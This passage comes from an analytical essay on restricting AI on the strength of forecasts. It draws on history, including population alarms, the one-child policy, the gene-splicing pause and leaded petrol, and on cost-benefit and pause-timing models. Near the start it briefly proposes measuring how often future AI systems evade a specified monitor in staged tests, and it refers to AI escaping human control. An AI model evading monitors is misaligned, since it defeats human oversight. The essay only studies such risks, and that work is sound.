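- *The inputs.* For AI, the equivalents of emissions are computing power, spending, the number of agents in use and what those agents have permission to do. If progress slows because investment collapses, a forecast of rapid progress may have had the wrong input but the right relationship between spending and ability.
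- *Intermediate predictions.* Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control should predict, for example, how often the systems of 2027 will evade a specified monitor in a staged test.
- *The reasons for precautions.* When a company delays a model or adds a safeguard, it should record which warning prompted the decision and how the model behaved before the change.
- *Old models.* Laboratories should preserve them securely, so that testers can compare their behaviour with and without later safeguards. A ban could prevent this. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop people from modifying advanced systems during the pause, which might include removing a safeguard for a test, so legislators who want to know later whether a ban was justified should exempt such research.

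Governments should also record exactly when each rule takes effect, because countries will adopt rules at different times and researchers can then compare those countries. The comparison could work for fraud or cyberattacks if every country counts incidents the same way. It can't work for a catastrophe that crosses borders, because a country with a strict ban would suffer along with its neighbours.

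## What followed when governments restricted on the strength of a forecast

Some governments have imposed harsh restrictions because of forecasts that proved wrong, while others have ignored accurate warnings. Nobody has a complete list of either, so the historical record gives only a rough idea of how often restrictions are mistaken. It shows more clearly the harm from these mistakes, which has ranged from a few months of delayed research to decades of coercion.

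### An infinite population by November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an equation under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Pielke (2026), a political scientist, explains that they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve is close to 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, so population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

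| Year | Years left | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1990 | 37 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 7 | 26.6 billion | Just under 8 billion |

The totals matched for three decades, but checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem sooner. On this curve, annual growth equals one divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and then slowed. Anyone who checked only the totals would have trusted the equation for some 20 years after its central assumption had failed.

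Von Foerster and his colleagues stated their assumption that population would go on growing as it had for two thousand years. Their projection correctly showed that the trend could not last. But they also proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population constant, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families as ways to do it. Families in most of the world chose to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling spread and people moved to cities. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

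Later warnings reached far more people. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people, used a computer model to simulate population and industry outgrowing the planet's resources. Recht treats both as forerunners of today's AI forecasts. Ehrlich's forecast failed more clearly, because the 1970s passed without the famine he described, while the main scenario in *The Limits to Growth* put the collapse in the 21st century.

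### How far forecasts drove the one-child policy

Pielke links this alarm to coercive programmes that caused enormous suffering, including India's forced sterilizations in the mid-1970s and China's one-child policy. Governments had other reasons to limit births, so the alarm did not necessarily cause these programmes, but there is good evidence of a connection in China's case.

Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, though Americans have usually seen it as the product of a repressive communist regime. Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union, brought those ideas to China's leaders. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a specialist in the control of machine systems who rose with the backing of Mao Zedong's trusted science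 adviser. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song freely altered the Club of Rome's work between 1978 and 1980, then persuaded the leadership that one child for almost every couple was the only solution. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* even says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking.

The leaders also wanted income per person to rise from about $700 in 1980 to about $2,880 in 2000 (in 2015 dollars), and ChinaFile reports that this seemed out of reach unless births fell. They were already campaigning for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. China would therefore probably have kept limiting births without Song. His projections seem mainly to have made the limit more severe.

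The weakest part of Song's case was the claim that nothing milder would work. Chinese women averaged nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. A leader could have accepted every projection that assumed a constant birth rate and still asked why the rate would stay constant when it had just halved. The government kept the policy until 2015, and officials enforced it with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilizations.

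### The pause on gene splicing

Scientists asked for the next restriction. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared a disaster if such a virus turned out to cause cancer in people (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed that part of the work.

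Two years later researchers could join DNA from almost any two organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

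The letter gave no probability of harm, and some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the several million people who received them showed no sign of extra cancers. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed the moratorium anyway.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Fredrickson notes that the experiments that looked most dangerous were also the most likely to show whether the danger was real. A permanent ban would have made the question unanswerable. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment, with four or five voting against. James Watson, who voted against, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict risk categories a working group had proposed.

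In the summer of 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to one where scientists work through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Scientists doing riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, which needed nutrients rarely found outside the laboratory and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. The rules banned some experiments.

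Researchers then tested each part of the fear separately. British scientists had reported at Asilomar that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, seldom passed its genes to other gut bacteria. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected.

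The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them and 18 months after the Falmouth workshop. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted the safest ones, and set up a procedure through which anyone could propose further changes. The NIH then amended the rules about every three months.

Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise Asilomar, accept that the people who saw no risk were right. Scientists have done millions of ordinary gene-splicing experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Most of these took place after the rules had gone, so the record is clear evidence of a false alarm rather than of rules that prevented harm. It provides little evidence about work that deliberately makes a dangerous virus more transmissible, such as the ferret flu experiments.

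The harm done by the pause is harder to establish. Berg and Singer think that scientists gained from their caution because it helped to avert restrictive national laws. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house. But the scientists' letter had also helped to provoke the political reaction. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, studied the matter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale warned in 1973 that safety precautions would take money from cancer research and slow it. When asked in 1977 whether he would call for the pause again, Berg said he did not know, according to the history of science magazine *Distillations*.

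### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms appeared in 2013. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, had published a collection of case studies in 2001 that consisted entirely of missed warnings, and it wanted to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for health and environmental cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions:

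1. Regulators suspected a risk and took compulsory measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%), that the risk did not exist.

Four of the 88 met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
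| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Governments restricted a product or technology in only two of the four false alarms. From 1977, American law required a warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism behind those cancers is irrelevant to people. American regulators also refused for years to approve new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. The other two false alarms led to the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

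If governments had restricted all 64 of the real risks, false alarms and undecided cases in the review, the share of false alarms would be 6% (4 in 64) if every undecided risk is real and 56% (36 in 64) if none is. The review cannot narrow that range. Dividing the 4 false alarms by all 88 cases gives 5%, but this is not the share of restrictions that were mistaken, because the 88 include 11 alarms that led to no regulation and 32 undecided cases that could turn out either way. The cases are also not a random sample of regulations. Critics had picked them out as mistakes, which, if anything, should have made false alarms unusually common among them.

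The second condition is also very hard to meet because scientists can seldom prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the UN's cancer research agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A restriction can make proof even harder by ending the exposure that researchers would need to study.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the analysis classed risks as real on weak grounds, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could lead to a non-existent risk being counted as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that false alarms would remain few. They also suspect that some companies complain of over-regulation as a deliberate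 tactic, which would explain why so many real hazards appear on critics' lists of supposed false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner's conclusion about harm is less secure. They found that the four mistakes did mainly economic damage, apart from some deaths and injuries from the flu vaccine. The federal government spent more than $100 million on those vaccinations and another $83 million on compensation. But the 88 cases include neither population control nor recombinant DNA, and adding the one-child policy alone would reverse the finding. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can quickly catch over-regulation, yet the saccharin warning stayed on labels until 2000.

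### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The effects of missing a warning can last even longer. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban the last types until 1999, and people are still dying of cancers from fibres they breathed in decades ago.

The European Environment Agency's second volume has a chapter on leaded petrol, which American companies began selling in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and some cities and states banned the fuel. An expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban as long as regulations controlled the fuel's use. The committee also called for more research, because longer experience might reveal slower harm.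 Lead from exhausts later damaged children's brains around the world. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in 2021.

The committee had in effect forecast safety after studying people exposed for only a short time. Its caveat was correct, but there was little pressure to investigate further because no restriction depended on the answer. Recombinant DNA researchers did have an incentive to investigate, because they could escape the strict rules only by producing evidence.

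The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and easy to assign, while the harms of doing nothing are vague and arrive later. With asbestos, a factory owner could add up the price of ventilation before anyone could name the victims. A restriction can also harm people without their knowing it. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, largely by preventing illness, but people with food poisoning don't know that an unapproved technology would have prevented it.

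### How the lists are chosen

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they never counted missed warnings by the same method. The agency's editors had sought out the missed warnings. For the first volume, they also invited industry to submit false alarms and received no suitable examples. This suggests that false alarms are hard to document, though the editors decided which examples were suitable.

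Lists of failed doomsday predictions have the same fault. A writer who wants to discredit AI forecasts can put *The Population Bomb* first and leave out asbestos, and one who wants to support them can do the reverse. Recht's list is a little more awkward than most because it includes warnings about climate change. He is more sympathetic to that cause, and its forecasts of average temperature have been largely accurate.

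For a fairer count, researchers would choose a body and a period before looking at what happened next, then list every warning the body issued in that period. For each warning, they would record whether the government acted, whether the harm occurred, and what other evidence shows about the danger. They would also need to include reassurances, such as the 1926 report on leaded petrol.

Even a perfect count of forecasts could not include a wrong forecast of safety from extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If experts on 1,000 planets correctly warned of a 20% chance of extinction, about 200 planets would lose everyone. Historians on the other 800 could truthfully write that every prediction of the end of the world had failed, and they would write the same if the risk had been zero. An unbroken record of survival is therefore weaker evidence against such warnings than it looks,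 although this does not show that any particular warning is correct. Disasters that leave survivors are more useful for judging forecasts, because people can record both the warnings that came true and the ones that did not.

### What regulation was expected to cost

Restrictions also depend on forecasts of their own cost, which researchers can check against later results. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' cost estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the findings of later studies. It counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure or if that figure fell within the estimate's stated margin of error. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for six.

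One reason was that companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Early industry estimates for the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the time of the study, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Another reason is that companies complain when an official estimate is too low but have no motive to correct one that is too high.

A less encouraging reason is that some rules achieved less than planned. If half the factories ignore a rule, it costs half as much and does about half as much good. Even when the forecast of total cost is exactly right, each unit of pollution removed can cost much more than expected. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, regulators expect 100 factories to spend $200,000 each to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25. The factories spend that much, but they were emitting only 50 units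 to begin with, so getting down to 25 removes only a third of the pollution that regulators expected.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Reduction in daily emissions | 7,500 units | 2,500 units |
| Cost per unit | $2,667 | $8,000 |

Regulators have also overestimated benefits more often than they have underestimated them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews of 22 rules, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least a quarter, estimated six about right and underestimated six.

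Opponents of a restriction often say that it will be ruinous. These results are a reason to discount such claims when the rule resembles those in the study, such as a requirement to install a safeguard, but they are much less relevant to a ban on developing a technology. Harrington and colleagues measured direct costs, mainly equipment and running expenses, and listed "retarded innovation" among the costs that regulators do not normally count. The largest cost of a ban on advanced AI could be the medicines and other inventions that never appear, and a study of filters and ventilation cannot show whether people overestimate that cost.

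### When the restriction went well

The restrictions on recombinant DNA turned out tolerably even though the fear behind them was wrong, and the ozone treaty worked even though the official forecast was too low. A third success comes from Hansen and Tickner's list. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told bacon producers to use less nitrite, rather than banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Inspectors helped factories that failed the tests to correct their methods. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the chemicals and still protected against botulism.

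In all three cases regulators restricted a particular experiment, chemical or process and left people another way to get most of the benefit. Biologists could work with weakened bacteria, bacon producers could add vitamin C, and refrigerator makers could switch to other gases. The one-child policy gave couples who wanted a second child no alternative.

The rules could also change in either direction as evidence arrived. The NIH loosened its guidelines, while governments tightened the ozone treaty until it covered almost all production of the gases. Both had set up a revision procedure early on, so changing the rules didn't require winning the original argument again. Song's policy rested on the claim that there was only one solution, which left little reason to plan for another.

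Governments can sometimes prepare to restrict or intervene without doing so immediately. In March 1976 a member of the committee advising on swine flu suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The committee never properly discussed the idea. David Sencer, who led the CDC, thought distribution would take too long, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have led to more deaths if the pandemic had come quickly, but since it never came, storage would have avoided the injuries and most of the compensation. The choice depended on whether the virus could spread faster than health workers could vaccinate, a narrower question than whether a pandemic was due.

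## How probable must the harm be before a restriction is worth its cost

Storing the swine flu vaccine would have cost less than mass vaccination, so a smaller chance of a pandemic could have justified it. People judge the same probability very differently when they have no cost to compare it with. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her outlook techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that this bewildered experts, and that they would want a number about a thousand times lower before calling an outlook techno-optimist.

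### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability of the harm without the restriction, *L* the size of the loss, *e* the share of the risk that the restriction removes, and *C* what it costs. The restriction prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth having when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *eL* gives the action threshold, *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose the loss is 100 times the cost (*L* = 100 and *C* = 1) and the restriction halves the risk (*e* = 0.5). The threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. The restriction is worth its cost at the AI experts' median of 3%, where it prevents an expected loss of 1.5, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, where it prevents only 0.19.

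The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and that output per person is about $85,000 a year. On those figures, the death of every American is a loss of about 118 years of national output. *L* = 100 therefore roughly represents that loss, and *C* = 1 represents a restriction that costs the country one year's output. The table keeps *L* at 100 and varies the other two.

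| Share of the risk removed (*e*) | Costs 1% of a year's output | Costs a year's output | Costs 10 years' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| −20% | Never | Never | Never |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is high enough to justify every cheap measure in the table that reduces the risk at all. A ban that cost ten years' worth of output would be justified only if the probability were at least 11%, even if the ban removed nearly all the danger.

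In the bottom row the restriction increases the risk, as in the earlier example of a national ban that raised it from 10% to 12%. No probability of harm can justify such a restriction, and a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case against it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk, but leave the argument for another essay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways this could happen. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ends.

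How much a ban reduces the risk depends heavily on whether other countries would join. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". A legislator who is unsure can weight each possible outcome by its probability. If a ban has a 60% chance of removing half the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by a fifth, it removes 22% of the risk on average (*e* = 0.22). The threshold for a ban costing a year's output then rises from 2% to 4.5%, and the experts' 3% forecast is no longer high enough to justify the ban.

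### When a better forecast would change the decision

More accurate forecasts help only if they could move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, and the threshold is 2%. The average is 1.69%, so a legislator who has to decide today should not restrict. A study that settled the question would have a 50% chance of showing that the probability is 3%. The legislator would then restrict, preventing an expected loss of 1.5 times the restriction's cost, for a net gain of half that cost. The study is therefore worth up to a quarter of the restriction's cost. If the restriction cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.2%. Both estimates would exceed it, so the study could not change the decision.

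Finding out whether a restriction works can be worth far more than a better estimate of the danger. Suppose the probability of harm, *p*, is 10%, and the harm would be 100 times the restriction's cost. The fraction of expected harm that the restriction prevents, *e*, is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.2, where a negative value means the restriction adds to the harm. Since *e* averages 0.15, restricting has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.15 × 100 − 1, or 0.5. A legislator who learned *e* first would restrict only if the measure worked, and would gain 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Learning *e* is therefore worth 1.5. If *e* stayed unknown but a study could show whether *p* is 5% or 15%, the study would be worth only 0.125, a twelfth as much.

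### What a pause buys

Evidence takes time to gather, and by the time it arrives it may be too late to restrict. A pause keeps that option open. Suppose the study worth 0.25 takes a year, the country loses 0.1 from a year's pause, and developers will release the system before the study ends unless they are paused. The country gains 0.15 overall if the study produces useful evidence and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, so the pause is worth having if the chance of useful evidence is above 0.1/0.25, or 40%. The study wouldn't require a pause if developers could carry on for the year without ruling out a later restriction.

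Some evidence comes only from using a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear, from learning by doing, as when a company discovers a fault by deploying a product more widely. A complete halt prevents learning by doing, as a permanent ban on gene splicing would have. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on growth that rises as reassuring evidence arrives. If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.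 The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

A pause also gives researchers time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*: at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, a rate of risk that adds up over time. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing for a month is approximately

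*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the share of later hazard that a month's safety research removes, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of keeping existing systems running for the month. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so the pause reduces hazard by a net 0.117 or so. If the research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause increases hazard by *w*.

| What companies do with their computing power during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Hazard removed per month at the start | Pausing stops helping after |
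|---|---|---|---|
| Use it all for customers | Half the usual | 0.057 | 14.8 months |
| Keep the usual share for safety research | Usual | 0.117 | 15.9 months |
| Move capability research over to safety | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | 16.7 months |

Late in the period, a pause makes matters worse because the existing systems are already dangerous and there is little further hazard to prevent. Delaying the pause for a while can still be best if safety research becomes more productive on stronger systems and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumed that this productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time for a 12-month pause moved from the start to the ninth month. This lowered the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

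Nobody has measured *m*. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That estimate is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the model cannot be evidence that pauses work that well. The model is more useful for showing the conditions under which a government can keep its promises. In the same scenario, suppose a government promises to cap the monthly risk at just under 5% and to delay no advance by more than a year. It cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

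### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible mistake. Economists who study irreversible investments usually find that uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a company can still build a factory next year but can't get its money back once it has built one. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic, and explains this as a race in which whoever waits may lose to a rival.

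Companies face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies put more into speed when the industry is more fragmented. Once there are enough of them, they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to go ahead is therefore weak evidence that the risk is worth taking, even for the company.

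Delay can also do permanent harm, because a cure can't bring back people who died before it arrived. Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. On the extreme assumption that advanced AI would immediately end nearly all deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die during the delay. Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation is also in danger.

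Restrictions can also become permanent. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium might turn into an unofficial ban, and that a government might keep the powers it built to enforce one and use them for other purposes. China's one-child policy lasted about 35 years, but it did end. A later government can usually repeal a mistaken restriction, though this doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. Because extinction can't be reversed at all, there is some reason to restrict first, unless the controls would be so strong that nobody could remove them.

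### What economists' models say about the trade-off

Economists have tried to work out how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones assumes that AI raises income by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10 is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly 6, which is below that threshold.

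How fast that ratio rises depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ.

- *If γ is 1*, the ratio is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. The accumulated risk of extinction is then 33%.
- *If γ is 2*, the ratio is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after four and a half years and a 4% risk.

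If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once whichever value of γ is right. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

Jones then considers a society that must either accept a one-off risk of extinction or do without AI for good. Bostrom makes a similar comparison, counting only the life expectancy of people now alive. The highest acceptable risk is the action threshold for a ban that removes all the danger and all the benefits.

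| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, γ just above 1 | 35% |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones: unlimited income at once, γ = 2 | 7.1% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% |
| Bostrom: 60 more years of life on average instead of 40 | 33% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 97% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because money can make people better off only up to a limit. That limit doesn't apply to longer life. A 10% risk would therefore justify a complete ban if AI only made people rich, but not if it also halved the death rate. People who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may actually disagree about how much it will improve medicine.

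Giving more weight to the future increases the effect. With unlimited income and a γ of 2, this lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it to 91% if they halve. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research, which might make waiting the best choice. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

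Most legislators are deciding how long to delay superintelligence, rather than choosing between allowing it now and banning it forever. Bostrom's next model therefore assumes that the risk falls each year as safety research advances. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive, assuming that success would bring 1,400 years of life.

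| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk fairly slowly. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, and there is no reason to wait for research that achieves nothing. In the 10% row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because another year's research would then remove only about two percentage points of risk, and deaths from ordinary causes during that year would cancel the gain.

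Few governments would accept a 19% chance of killing everyone, and the model produces that figure only because it excludes people not yet born. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 analysis, which did count them, could justify very long delays. He also argues that a short pause is most useful after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself. Such a pause should end early if the tests go well and continue otherwise.

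Governments can also spend money on safety while development continues. In his 2025 paper, Jones concludes that spending is worthwhile only if

*ξ* × *T* × WTP > 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's entire output would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of output. Jones's central values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of it removable. With the other values unchanged, the break-even risk is about 0.33%. This is slightly below the superforecasters' median, but their forecast covers the period to 2100, not ten years.

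With the central values, the best level of spending on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of national output a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and the best level averaged 8.1%, without counting future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. But Jones had no data on how much spending reduces the risk, so the case for spending 8% depends on a guess about that effect.

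### Pascal's wager

As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/(*eL*) shrinks towards zero. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs every earthly cost. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. If that is 10 quadrillion people, a one-in-a-trillion risk, which someone could easily make up, amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

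Opponents of restrictions can make the same kind of argument by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance that a ban will prevent 10 quadrillion future people from ever living. The decision then depends on which of two baseless numbers is larger.

One reply is to limit the size of the loss being counted. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that democratic governments cannot rely on the interests of vast future populations, since that argument would require them to pursue safety even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. At $10 million a life, a measure that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $5 per person. A government can reasonably consider spending that much, and limiting the loss in this way prevents tiny probabilities from justifying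 enormous sacrifices.

It is also reasonable to give less weight to a probability supported by little evidence. If a stranger threatens to kill a thousand people unless you hand over your wallet, and then raises the threat to a billion, the second threat is far harder to believe. If the probability you assign to the threat falls as fast as the number of threatened deaths rises, the larger threat gives you no more reason to hand over the wallet. The same discount matters for ordinary forecasts. A legislator who gives a 20% chance that the experts' 3% estimate is well founded, and who would otherwise put the risk at 0.01%, arrives at about 0.6%. This is too low to justify the restriction with a 2% threshold but high enough to justify a less burdensome one.

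Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would be simpler, but which risks are ignored would then depend on how people divide them up. A danger of 1 in 100,000 a year is above a cut-off of one in a million. Measured daily, the same danger is about 1 in 36 million, so it would be ignored.

The most direct reply is that the estimates in dispute are not tiny. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a measure that halved the risk would be worth $19,000 per person. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, which is why they insist that the estimates have no sound basis. Their objection is serious, but it concerns the evidence for *p* and would be just as strong if the possible loss were modest.

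### The precautionary principle

People who distrust all these calculations often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak one: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This fits the threshold formula, because an uncertain *p* is still not zero and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires *C* and *e*. The weak form is a reason not to wait for proof before acting, but it does not determine which measures to take.

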